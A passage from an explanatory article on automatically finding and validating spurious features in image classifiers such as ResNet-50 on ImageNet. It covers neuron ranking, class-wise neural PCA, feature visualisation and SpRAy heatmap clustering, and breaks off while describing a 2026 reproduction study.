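# Finding spurious features in large image datasets automatically, and validating them

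## What a spurious feature is and what has to be shown

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list. It learns to do this from labelled examples, and it can learn to rely on an object's usual surroundings as well as the object itself. For example, people often photograph hummingbirds at bird feeders. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of the hummingbird training images in ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, and part of a feeder in another 15%. They also found photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four different classifiers all labelled "hummingbird".

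The bird's bill and wings are core features because they are part of the object the label names. The feeder is a correlated feature because it often appears with the object in the data but is not part of it. A correlated feature becomes a spurious feature when a model uses it as evidence for the object, and a harmful spurious feature when it triggers the prediction even though the object is absent. These distinctions come from Neuhaus and colleagues, and *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for testing classifiers against misleading backgrounds, also adopts them. Others, such as Singla and Feizi in *Salient ImageNet* (2021), use "spurious" more loosely, for any feature that is likely to occur with the object without being part of it, which is here called a correlated feature, whether or not a model uses it.

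Neuhaus and colleagues concede that a proper definition is difficult, and their formal version shows why. It requires that some images show the feature with the object and that others show the feature without it. That condition alone would count wings as a spurious feature of a bird species, since other birds have wings. The definition excludes wings by also requiring that the feature be "not part of the object", but applying this requirement means judging what the label means, which people sometimes dispute.

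Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of sorting birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is irrelevant if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but if the aim is to classify them by habitat, the water matters and the bird's appearance doesn't. The survey uses "spurious correlation" for a pattern in the data and "shortcut" for a model's use of that pattern. It treats "Clever Hans behaviour" as another name for a shortcut, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed how researchers use the word "spurious". In statistics it means non-causal, but very few of the papers they coded relied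 on a causal definition. The others called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, would not hold on new data, would not be used by a human, or could do social harm. A search for features that are not part of the object applies the relevance standard, and a feature can fail that standard while passing the others.

### From pixels to a prediction

Most of this research uses the version of ImageNet from an annual competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes. This version has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with at most 1,300 per class and usually close to that, plus 50 validation images and 100 test images for each class. The organisers gathered the photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and paid workers confirmed that each one contained the object. Each image has only one label, so a hummingbird picture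 is labelled "hummingbird" whether or not a feeder is visible. In a class of 1,300 images, 15% is about 195 pictures with a visible feeder, which is enough for a model to learn from, but a person would be unlikely to come across them by chance among 1.28 million images.

A neural network classifier passes the pixels through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. The penultimate layer holds the last set before the class scores. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, there are 2,048 of these values, and some of them rise when a recognisable thing, such as a flower or a patch of grass, is in the picture. For every class the network stores one weight per value. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

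logit of class k = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈v₂₀₄₈ + b

The result is the logit, the raw score for that class. A final step turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

Because the score is a sum, an image can score high for hummingbird without containing a bird. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long bill adds 6 to the hummingbird logit, a feeder adds 5, and the best rival class has a logit of 4. Either the bill or the feeder alone is then enough to give hummingbird the highest logit. Training adjusts the weights to raise the correct label's score on the training images, and a positive weight for feeders helps on a few hundred of them.

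### Four groups of images

To find out whether a feature matters to a model, researchers compare its outputs across four groups of images: those with the object and the feature, those with the object but not the feature, those with the feature but not the object, and those with neither. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, set the groups out for vision-language models, which relate images to text and can answer a question such as "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" Two differences in the rate of "yes" answers then define the spurious gap:

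- recognition gap = rate of "yes" with object and feature − rate of "yes" with object only
- false-detection gap = rate of "yes" with feature only − rate of "yes" with neither

For a classifier, "yes" means that it predicts the class in question.

In the hydrant example, Llama-3.2 recognised the hydrant 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse, a gap of 13 points. It also reported a hydrant in hydrant-free street scenes seven times as often as in random hydrant-free images. The newer Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model released in February 2026, shows the same pattern. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, its recognition rate averaged 96.9% with the spurious feature present and 86.4% without it. Its false detection rate averaged 6.8% with the feature and 0.3% without it. These averages use the strongest feature found for each object, so a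 typical correlated feature would show a smaller gap.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) introduced the measure for recognition only. It sorted each class's validation images by how strongly they showed the class's spurious features, and defined the gap as the drop in accuracy from the top of that ranking to the bottom. The gap varied much more between classes than between models, which the paper attributes to the models having learned from the same data.

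A model may recognize hydrants less often in real photographs of warehouses than in real photographs of streets. The hydrants in warehouses may also be smaller, darker or partly hidden, and any of these could lower recognition even if the missing street has no effect. Claiming that the model relies on the street therefore goes further than claiming that the recognition rates differ, because reliance is the degree to which changing the feature changes the output.

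### Correlation, reliance and error

Three claims about a feature are easy to confuse: that it correlates with the label in the data, that the model relies on it, and that this reliance causes errors. An example with invented counts has two models trained on the same 2,000 bird photographs, half of them of hummingbirds.

| Group | Images in the dataset | Model A: "hummingbird" per 100 test images | Model B: "hummingbird" per 100 test images |
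|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird and feeder | 300 | 90 | 97 |
| Hummingbird, no feeder | 700 | 90 | 87 |
| Feeder, no hummingbird | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| Neither | 990 | 2 | 2 |

Feeders correlate strongly with hummingbirds. They appear in 30% of the hummingbird pictures and 1% of the others, so 97% of the pictures with a feeder show a hummingbird. Yet Model A's output is the same with and without the feeder, so both of its gaps are zero and there is no sign that it uses the feeder. Model B was trained on the same pictures but has a recognition gap of 10 points and a false-detection gap of 38 points.

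Something close to this happened with real models. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the set have a source tag in the corner. Cutting out the tag significantly lowered the horse score of an older type of classifier, a Fisher-vector model, but hardly changed the score of a neural network. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's prediction from "car" to "horse". The network may have relied less on the tag because it had already been trained on other images.

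In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) produced the same split in a controlled experiment with planted features, which researchers add to the data themselves so that the right answer is known. They made each image by stacking two small pictures. The lower one, a coat or a dress, was the core feature, and the upper one matched the label perfectly in training. In one version the upper picture was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to learn than coats and dresses, and in the other it was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, scored above 99% on held-out images in both versions. When the researchers blanked out the upper half, accuracy stayed at 99% in the version with photographs but fell to 51%, no better than guessing, in the version with digits. The model had relied almost entirely on the digits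 and hardly at all on the photographs, although both were perfectly correlated with the label.

A model may even rely on a feature that is easy to learn over one that predicts the class better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, made images containing a circle and a square, each coloured to indicate the class with a chosen reliability. When the circle was much larger than the square, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour, even though the square's colour predicted the class better. They suggest that this may help explain why models use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does. Counting which things appear together in a dataset can therefore produce only candidates, meaning features that a search has proposed but nobody has yet tested on a model.

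Two other early cases are usually cited alongside the horse, but they rest on a different kind of evidence. In one, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), researchers deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow. They used 20 hand-picked images, with snow behind every wolf and none of the huskies, to see whether people would notice. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned the snow before they saw explanations of the model's predictions, and 25 did afterwards. The experiment shows that explanations can help people notice such a problem, but it doesn't measure how often models go wrong in this way.

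The other case is pneumonia. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a model that based its diagnoses on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. The evidence in the original study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), is less direct. Its well-known heatmap, an overlay marking the image regions said to drive a prediction, highlights a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but it comes from a separate network trained to identify the hospital. To test the pneumonia models, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues varied how much more common the disease was at one hospital than at the other. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where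 0.5 is guessing. With equal rates at the two hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from a third hospital system. With rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The model was evidently using something that revealed the hospital, but not necessarily the token, since most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify where it came from.

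Reliance on a spurious feature need not cause errors. Model B in the table finds more hummingbirds than Model A when a feeder is present, and people also use context to recognize objects that are hard to make out. How much harm this reliance does depends on the images the model is later used on. Murali and colleagues use "harmful" differently, for a feature whose correlation with the label makes the training task easier for a given model. Their definition covers how the model learns but not what it predicts when the object is missing.

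### Two kinds of harm

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a harmful spurious feature leads to wrong predictions. In a spurious class extension, the model assigns a class to images that show only the feature. It labels feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves "koala". With a spurious shared feature, two classes contain the feature but one has more training images of it, and the feature causes the model to assign images of the other class to that one. For example, jets of water appear more often in pictures of fireboats than in pictures of fountains, and the classifiers label many fountains "fireboat".

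The two can overlap. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear in pictures of bees. Some photographs of bees on a feeder are classified as "hummingbird", even though they contain no hummingbird and "bee" is one of the 1,000 classes.

One objection to the feeder example is that a classifier with 1,000 classes and none for feeders has to choose some class for a picture of an empty feeder, and no choice is correct. This objection is fair when the model assigns "hummingbird" a low probability, but weaker when the probability is high. It doesn't apply to the pictures that contain a bee, because a correct class was available for them.

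Ordinary test accuracy can reveal that a model mistakes fountains for fireboats, because the test set contains fountains with water jets and each one the model labels "fireboat" counts as an error. It has almost no chance of revealing that a model mistakes empty feeders for hummingbirds, because every test image was chosen to contain one of the 1,000 objects, which excludes photographs of a feeder alone. In the training images, Neuhaus and colleagues found the hummingbird feeder only in pictures labelled "hummingbird". If the test images follow the same pattern, relying on the feeder can only raise the score. Delzer and Bender note more generally that test data often share the spurious correlations of the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will do elsewhere.

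On a test set with the same mix of images as the table, the invented Model A would be right 94.0% of the time and Model B 93.8%, so overall accuracy would barely distinguish them. Model B labels 40% of feeder pictures without hummingbirds "hummingbird", but only 10 of the 2,000 images are of this kind, and its better results on hummingbirds at feeders cancel its worse results on the rest. Examining a model's mistakes does not solve the problem either, because, as Singla and Feizi point out, a model could use a spurious feature to classify every image correctly, leaving no mistakes to examine. To measure the effect, Neuhaus and colleagues had to collect photographs from outside the test set that show the feature without the object. They named this dataset Spurious ImageNet.

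## Searching the features a classifier has learned

A classifier computes its logits from the values in its penultimate layer, so a feature can affect the prediction only by changing those values. This makes the layer a natural place to look for spurious features. Most earlier methods required people to list suspected features first, such as pasture behind cows, and then label images for each one. Singla and Feizi object that this costs too much on a dataset the size of ImageNet and misses any feature that nobody thought of. Searching the penultimate layer requires no list, because training has already shaped its values to tell the classes apart.

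Networks carry information that they don't use. In an experiment in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), researchers coloured pictures of clothing with ten colours and trained a network to recognise the garments. Even when the colours were random, and so useless for the task, a simple linear classifier could identify them from the network's intermediate activity. Finding a neuron that responds to bird feeders is therefore not enough to show that a classifier relies on them. The search also has to account for the weight that connects the neuron to the class.

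Some methods, such as *UNBOX* (2026), use only the network's output probabilities, so they suit models whose weights are secret. *UNBOX* refines a text prompt for an image generator until the generated pictures score highly for a class, and then analyzes what the pictures contain. For "daisy", this pointed to the vegetation in the background. With access to the weights, researchers can be more exact by dividing a logit among the parts of the network that produced it.

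### Ranking neurons by their average effect

Singla and Feizi start with a ResNet-50 that is an adversarially robust model, meaning one trained to resist small malicious image changes. They run the ImageNet training images through it and record the 2,048 neuron values for each. For every class they take the images that the network assigns to that class, average each neuron's value over them, and multiply the average by the neuron's weight for the class:

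importance of neuron j for class k = (mean value of neuron j on images predicted as k) × (weight from neuron j to class k)

This is the neuron's average contribution to the logit. Suppose one neuron has a mean value of 3 and a weight of 0.1, while another has a mean value of 1 and a weight of 2. The first contributes 0.3 and the second contributes 2, so the second ranks higher even though it is less active. A neuron that carried only unused information, like the random colours, would have a weight near zero and rank near the bottom.

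Singla and Feizi selected the five neurons with the highest importance for inspection in each of 232 classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* extended this to all 1,000 classes, giving 5,000 class-neuron pairs. The same neuron can appear in many pairs. Neuron 595 responds to flowers, which are a core feature of "daisy" but only a correlated feature of "monarch butterfly". Neuron 925 was identified as spurious for black swans, red-breasted mergansers, American coots and hippopotamuses, all of which spend much of their time in water.

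The ranking identifies each neuron only by number, so a person has to work out what the neuron responds to. Singla and Feizi provide three displays to help with this.

- **Most activating images.** These are the five images predicted as the class on which the neuron's value is highest. Whatever they have in common is probably what the neuron detects.
- **Heatmaps.** A ResNet-50 calculates each penultimate value by averaging over a coarse grid of responses that covers the picture. Enlarging the grid to the size of the picture and laying it on top shows where the response came from. In one example, where ground, water and sky were all possible explanations, the heatmap marked the ground.
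- **Feature attacks.** The researchers alter the pixels of an image in 25 small steps, each chosen to raise the neuron's value. This exaggerates whatever the neuron detects. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron was responding to the wires.

People then judge whether what they see is part of the object. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to describe, from the same kind of material, each of the top five neurons of a robust ResNet-50 for six Salient ImageNet classes.

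### Why the network has to be robust

Feature attacks work poorly on an ordinary network. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, took pairs of unrelated photographs and altered one of each pair until its penultimate-layer values nearly matched those of the other. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered photograph looked almost the same as it had before. A neuron's value can therefore rise a great deal without any visible change to the image. When the researchers generated images to maximise a single neuron's value, they usually got patterns that meant nothing to a person.

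Adversarial training removes most of these invisible ways to raise a neuron's value. At each step, it finds the small change to an image that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed image. Small changes then affect the neurons less, so raising a neuron's value a lot requires a visible change, such as adding stripes. Engstrom and colleagues found that maximising one neuron of a ResNet-50 trained this way produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, including random noise. The pattern also appeared in the real test images that activated the neuron most, which is good evidence that it wasn't an artefact of the method.

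Robustness reduces accuracy. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the robust ResNet-50 used for Salient ImageNet classifies 57.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 81.2% for a well-trained ordinary ResNet-50. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained models on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did, so the robust network may too. They explain this with a simple linear model. An attacker can change an image only by a limited amount, and must spread that change more thinly if the classifier uses the background as well as the object. The effect was stronger for the type of adversarial training used for Salient ImageNet, which limits the total size of the change, than for the type that limits the change to each pixel.

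A network that leans towards backgrounds is a reasonable tool for finding spurious features. *Spuriosity Rankings* defends its use because it is more likely to overlook core features than spurious ones. But it may also propose features that an ordinary model hardly uses, so each candidate still needs a test on the model people intend to use.

### Splitting the logit into components

Ranking features by average effect favours those present in most images of a class. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the hummingbird logit in the 15% of hummingbird images that show a feeder, and nothing in the rest. Its average contribution is 1.5. A neuron that adds 2 for feathers in every image ranks higher, even though the feeder neuron has five times the effect when a feeder is visible.

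Neuhaus and colleagues instead use a four-step method called class-wise neural PCA. It applies principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique for finding the directions in which data vary most, to one class at a time.

1. For an image x, multiply each of the 2,048 neuron values by its weight for class k, and keep the products separate. Together they form the weighted feature vector ψ(x). The logit is the sum of its entries plus the constant b.
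2. Average ψ over all training images labelled k. Call this average m, and subtract it from each image's vector, so that what remains is the way the image differs from a typical member of its class.
3. Calculate the class covariance matrix, C = Σ (ψ(x) − m)(ψ(x) − m)ᵀ, where the sum runs over the training images of the class. Each entry shows whether two of the products tend to rise and fall together.
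4. Find the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of C. These are directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The first is the direction in which the images of the class vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on.

Each eigenvector defines a component. The contribution of component l to the logit is

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψ(x) − m))

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The second factor measures how far the image lies along the direction, and the first converts that distance into logit points. The complete logit is then

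logit of class k = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α₂₀₄₈(x) + (sum of the entries of m) + b

The split is exact because the eigenvectors are a full set of perpendicular axes, and adding up an image's positions along all of them recovers ψ(x) − m. The last two terms are the same for every image, so all differences between images appear in the α values.

A small example with invented numbers shows the calculation. The network has three neurons, which respond to a bill, to red petal shapes and to glass. A feeder with plastic flowers activates the second and third neurons together. The table lists the weighted values for four hummingbird training pictures and one picture of an empty feeder. The constant b is −5.

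| Picture | Bill neuron | Petal neuron | Glass neuron | α₁ | α₂ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at feeder, close | 9 | 6 | 8 | +7 | +1 | 18 |
| Hummingbird at feeder, distant | 7 | 6 | 8 | +7 | −1 | 16 |
| Hummingbird alone, close | 9 | 0 | 0 | −7 | +1 | 4 |
| Hummingbird alone, distant | 7 | 0 | 0 | −7 | −1 | 2 |
| Empty feeder (not a training picture) | 0 | 6 | 8 | +7 | −8 | 9 |

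The average of the four training pictures is m = (8, 3, 4), whose entries add up to 15. Subtracting it from the first picture leaves (1, 3, 4). The covariance matrix has the rows (4, 0, 0), (0, 36, 48) and (0, 48, 64), and its first eigenvector is v₁ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which combines the petal and glass neurons. The first picture's position along v₁ is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the entries of v₁ add up to 1.4, so α₁ = 1.4 × 5 = 7. The second eigenvector is (1, 0, 0), the bill neuron alone, and gives α₂ = 1. The pictures don't vary along the third eigenvector, so it contributes 0. The logit is therefore 7 + 1 + 0 + 15 − 5 = 18, the same as adding up the row directly.

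The bill neuron ranks first by average contribution, with 8, ahead of glass with 4 and petals with 3. Neural PCA ranks the feeder first because the feeder accounts for most of the difference between hummingbird pictures. It also combines two neurons that a person inspecting them separately might have described as "flowers" and "glass". In the last row, the empty feeder scores 9, more than either picture of a hummingbird on its own.

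The example also shows that neural PCA can miss a feature that appears in every image of a class. The α values measure departures from the class average, and the constant 15 already includes 7 points for the petals and glass of an average picture. If every training picture had contained an identical feeder, those two neurons would not have varied, and the feeder's whole contribution would have been part of the constant. A ranking by average effect would have caught it. Neural PCA is therefore better suited to features present in only some images of a class, and average importance to those that are nearly always there.

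### An image synthesised from grey

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes, far too many for people to inspect. To narrow them down, Neuhaus and colleagues have the network reveal what each component responds to in a picture that starts out empty. They take a plain grey image g, with every colour channel at 0.5, and look for the change δ that raises the component most:

maximise αₗ(g + δ), with the length of δ at most 30

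The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a common input size for these networks, a length of 30 allows a typical change of about 0.08 per value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The search takes 200 steps.

The grey start and the tight limit both differ from Salient ImageNet. A feature attack begins with a training image that already activates the neuron strongly, so an image with a feeder in it may end up with a more vivid feeder. A grey image contains neither a bird nor a feeder, so whatever appears must come from the component. The limit keeps the optimisation from pushing the component to extreme values, because doing so tends to produce exaggerated patterns. Like feature attacks, this step requires a robust network, because an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise. Neuhaus and colleagues used a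 ResNet-50 trained to resist several kinds of small change at once.

For each class, the researchers then keep the 128 components with the largest variance, since the variance falls off quickly after the first few, and synthesise an image for each. They run the classifier on all 128 images and keep the ten it gives the highest probability of belonging to the class. For all of ImageNet, they synthesise 128,000 images, and people see 10,000 of them.

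The second stage steers the search towards harmful spurious features. The optimisation targets only one component, one of 2,048 terms in the logit, and not the class probability itself. If the resulting image shows a feeder and no bird, and the classifier still predicts hummingbird with high probability, the feeder is probably enough to trigger the prediction. If the probability is low, the component may still be a spurious feature that supports the prediction when the bird is present, but the rule will tend to drop it.

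Researchers disagree about how far to trust such images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, cites an experiment in which synthesised images gave people no better insight into a network than real images did, and later work showing that an adversary can manipulate the synthesised images without harming the model's accuracy. Many synthesised images also show nothing a person can name. These objections concern feature visualisation in general rather than robust networks. Neuhaus and colleagues say that the most activating training images are in principle enough to identify a spurious feature, and they use the synthesised image mainly to judge whether the feature is harmful.

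A later method from the same group does not need a robust network. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, adjust the inputs of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, until its picture strongly activates a chosen neuron. The generator keeps the pictures realistic, which would otherwise require adversarial training, so the method works on any classifier whose gradients are available. In an ordinary network, an SE-ResNet, it distinguished four neurons that each responded to a different kind of water. *DiG-IN* also compares the method with the feature attacks of Salient ImageNet. The attacks raised the neurons' values further, but mostly produced artificial patterns and often lowered the classifier's confidence in the class. The *DiG-IN* pictures were clearer, with more sand around a fiddler crab or more dry grass around a prairie chicken.

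The drawback is that some of what appears in the picture comes from the generator. Engstrom and colleagues had raised this problem in 2019 with earlier ways of making synthesised images look natural. They argued that the more assumptions a method builds in about how pictures should look, the harder it is to tell which parts of the result reflect the classifier. Any feature the generator cannot draw will also be missing from the picture.

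### Neurons and components compared

Neuhaus and colleagues compared the two searches on the same network, the robust ResNet-50 from Salient ImageNet, so that differences between models could not affect the result. For "hummingbird", the top five neurons showed similar groups of pictures, and none revealed the feeder. The top five components separated the pictures into more distinct groups, including birds at feeders. On the researchers' own robust network, component 2 corresponds to the 15% of training images with a visible feeder, and component 3 to the 15% with part of one.

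When Neuhaus and colleagues tested the Salient ImageNet network on pictures of feeders without birds, they found that it relied on the feeder too. It also relied on graffiti for "freight car" and on plants for "koala". The earlier search, which examined the five neurons with the largest average effect, had missed all three features.

Hummingbirds could be an unusual case, so the researchers repeated the comparison for all 1,000 classes. They took the five most activating training images for each of the top five neurons and each of the top five components, then compared each image with the most similar one from another neuron or component. The components' images were less alike than the neurons' on all three measures of similarity. The researchers caution that these measures were designed for near-copies and may mean little for very different images. A simpler count of identical images also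 showed more overlap among the neurons. For "badger", three of the top five neurons had exactly the same five images, so inspecting all three would reveal no more than inspecting one.

The components varied more than the neurons, so they produced more candidate spurious features. For "king snake", nearly all the neurons showed the snake, while one component showed the hands holding it. For "groom", four neurons showed much the same scene, while three components separated the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees.

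Many single neurons also have to represent more than one feature, because a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 of them for 1,000 classes. *NeuronTune* (2025), a method for reducing reliance on spurious features, assumes that each neuron generally contains a mixture of core and spurious parts. Components can combine neurons, which gives them a better chance of isolating a feature that the network has spread over several.

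Two components at right angles can still have the same meaning. For "English foxhound", two of the top five components showed a white fence, and for "lumbermill", two pairs of components showed largely the same logs and planks. The method separates directions in which the weighted values vary, and a network may encode one visible thing along several of them. Even so, the worst class for components had 10 pairs of identical images, compared with 28 for neurons.

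A comparison based on results is harder to interpret. The earlier search had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, but Neuhaus and colleagues built that dataset from features their own method had found, so it was bound to favour neural PCA, as they acknowledge. In total, the neuron search produced more features labelled spurious, though under a looser labelling rule. The comparison on a shared network is better evidence, and it supports the narrower conclusion that when people can inspect only five items per class, components show them a wider range of pictures.

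*SALVE* (2025) still ranks by the average, applying it to the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity with a few active features from a large dictionary. The paper presents the low ranking of rarely active features as an advantage because it filters out noise. This is reasonable if the aim is to find what typically identifies a class, but in a search for spurious features it can filter out a feeder that appears in 15% of the pictures.

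### Features the search can miss

Both searches inspect only a small part of the network. Five neurons are 0.2% of a ResNet-50's penultimate layer, and ten components are 0.5% of all components. In Salient ImageNet, spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than at the top, so stopping at five probably missed many. Singla and Feizi recommend looking at more neurons for a thorough analysis, and say other layers might also be informative. The searches are limited because inspecting more takes more human time.

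Both searches also examine a single network. *Spuriosity Rankings* argues that this matters little, since models trained on the same data tend to share their spurious features. Across 89 models, the average correlation between two models' class-by-class spurious gaps was 0.69. This is good evidence that features found in the robust network also matter to other models, but weaker evidence about features that other models use and the robust network doesn't, because the rankings contain only features found in the robust network.

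According to the paper, such omissions should mostly be meaningless pixel patterns, but they could also include textures. Augustin and colleagues generated images that a robust model recognised with high confidence but an ordinary model of the same design did not. The objects kept their shapes but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, which suggests that the robust model depended less on texture. If an ordinary classifier relied on the texture of a particular fabric or wall, a search of a robust network might miss that feature.

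Some features are hard to see because they have no particular place in the picture. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may not work for signals such as gender or race, which heatmaps and feature attacks can't easily show. Blur is also hard to show. If most pictures of one class were slightly out of focus, a neuron might respond to the blur, but its heatmap could cover the whole picture or settle on the object, and a person would have little reason to call the feature spurious. Neural PCA has the same difficulty, since the person inspecting a component looks for an object that doesn't belong to the class.

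*Spuriosity Rankings* added the step of looking at the images that activate a neuron least, which can help in interpreting the neuron. It also introduced a faster way to search a new dataset, by keeping the robust ImageNet network fixed and training only a new final layer, which takes minutes. The researchers tried it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with the task of telling blond hair from brown. Heatmaps for some important neurons fell on the face instead of the hair, which by itself could have meant many things. But the people in the most activating portraits appeared to be of one race and those in the least activating portraits of another, so the researchers concluded that a classifier trained on these pictures would probably make more mistakes on blond people with brown skin.

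## Clustering heatmaps and reading sparse features

Ranking neurons or components shows what a network responds to across a whole class, but it doesn't group the images by the evidence the network uses. For example, a model may identify most horses by their shape and a fifth of them by a tag in the corner. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to separate such groups. It makes a heatmap for every image of a class and clusters similar heatmaps. If the model uses two kinds of evidence, the heatmaps should form two clusters.

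### How SpRAy groups images

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class score among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards, and each neuron passes its share of the score to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

relevance of neuron i = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × (relevance of neuron j)

Here zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j. If a neuron with a relevance of 10 received contributions of 3 and 2 from its two inputs, those inputs get relevances of 6 and 4. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the class score.

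The clustering then takes four steps, which Delzer and Bender set out in detail.

1. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the later steps.
2. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. A common choice for the strength of the link is sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical heatmaps and falls towards 0 as they differ more.
3. Put the strengths in a matrix S and each heatmap's total strength in a diagonal matrix D, and find the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S. If the heatmaps fall into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups keep a few weak links, so researchers look for a jump after the first few small eigenvalues and take the number before the jump as the number of clusters.
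4. Look at the images and heatmaps in each cluster and decide what they have in common.

For the older of the two PASCAL VOC classifiers, SpRAy found four clusters of horse pictures. One showed horses with riders, and another showed hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two came from the source tag, one for portrait pictures and one for landscape, probably because the tag falls in a different part of the frame in each format. SpRAy treats heatmaps as similar when they highlight the same place, so it works better for watermarks than for feeders, which can be anywhere in the picture.

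SpRAy also revealed that the neural network had learned to use image padding to recognise aeroplanes, which nobody had suspected. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the others at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding method changed the network's output considerably, which confirmed that the cluster reflected a real dependence.

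### The extension to ImageNet

Reading eigenvalues by hand is practical for 20 classes but not for 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) replaced this step with a score for each class. The score measures the distance between clusters relative to the spread within them, averaged over several ways of clustering the same heatmaps. A high score suggests that the model treats some images of the class very differently from the rest.

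The researchers applied the score to VGG-16, a network from 2014, and checked 103 ImageNet classes by eye: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score was good at separating classes with a suspicious feature from classes without one. In the other two groups it did no better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained such features. The researchers used their own judgement to decide which classes had a suspicious feature.

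The clusters included watermarks on cartons and garbage trucks, a grey border around mountain bikes, and mannequins wearing stoles. The class "laptop" scored very high because it contained many near-copies of one picture. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of the 32 clusters showed ordinary swimming trunks, and only the third showed the bare male torsos the researchers were looking for. They concluded that a person still has to make the final decision.

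A bright patch on a heatmap is also weak evidence that the patch has much effect on the model. When Anders and colleagues pasted the garbage-truck watermark into every validation image, accuracy hardly fell, and a small watermark from the "carton" class also had little effect. A jigsaw cutting pattern reduced accuracy sharply, but that pattern is what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle, so it is better described as a core feature of the class.

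Heatmaps have an advantage over a network's raw activity. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and trained a network on them. They tried to find the patched pictures by looking for outliers along the direction in which the network's activity for aeroplanes varied most. This worked barely better than guessing, because the patched pictures also contained aeroplanes and the patch was only a minor source of variation. Neural PCA partly avoids this problem by weighting the activity for the class and examining many directions instead of one.

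### A reproduction with known answers

Most evidence for SpRAy consisted of striking examples until April 2026, when Delzer and Bender tested it on data for which they knew which images contained the spurious feature. They used five datasets, each with two classes:

- **Squares:** synthetic pictures of a dark or bright square, with the brightness of the background as the spurious feature.
- **CelebA Smiling:** portraits of smiling and unsmiling people, with a watermark whose opacity went with the label.
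- **CelebA Blond:** portraits of blond and other people, with gender as the spurious feature.
- **Camelyon17:** microscope pictures of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, whose pictures differ in colour.
- **Follicles:** 1,507 microscope pictures of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as the spurious feature.

Follicles already contained a correlation, which the researchers did not change. For each of the other four, they drew 1,000 images, half from each class, and made the correlation extremely strong. In one version, 98% of one class had the feature and 98% of the other lacked it, which left two rare groups of 10 images each. In the other version, one class was split evenly and 98% of the other lacked the feature, which left one rare group of 10. The training set included only eight images from each rare group.

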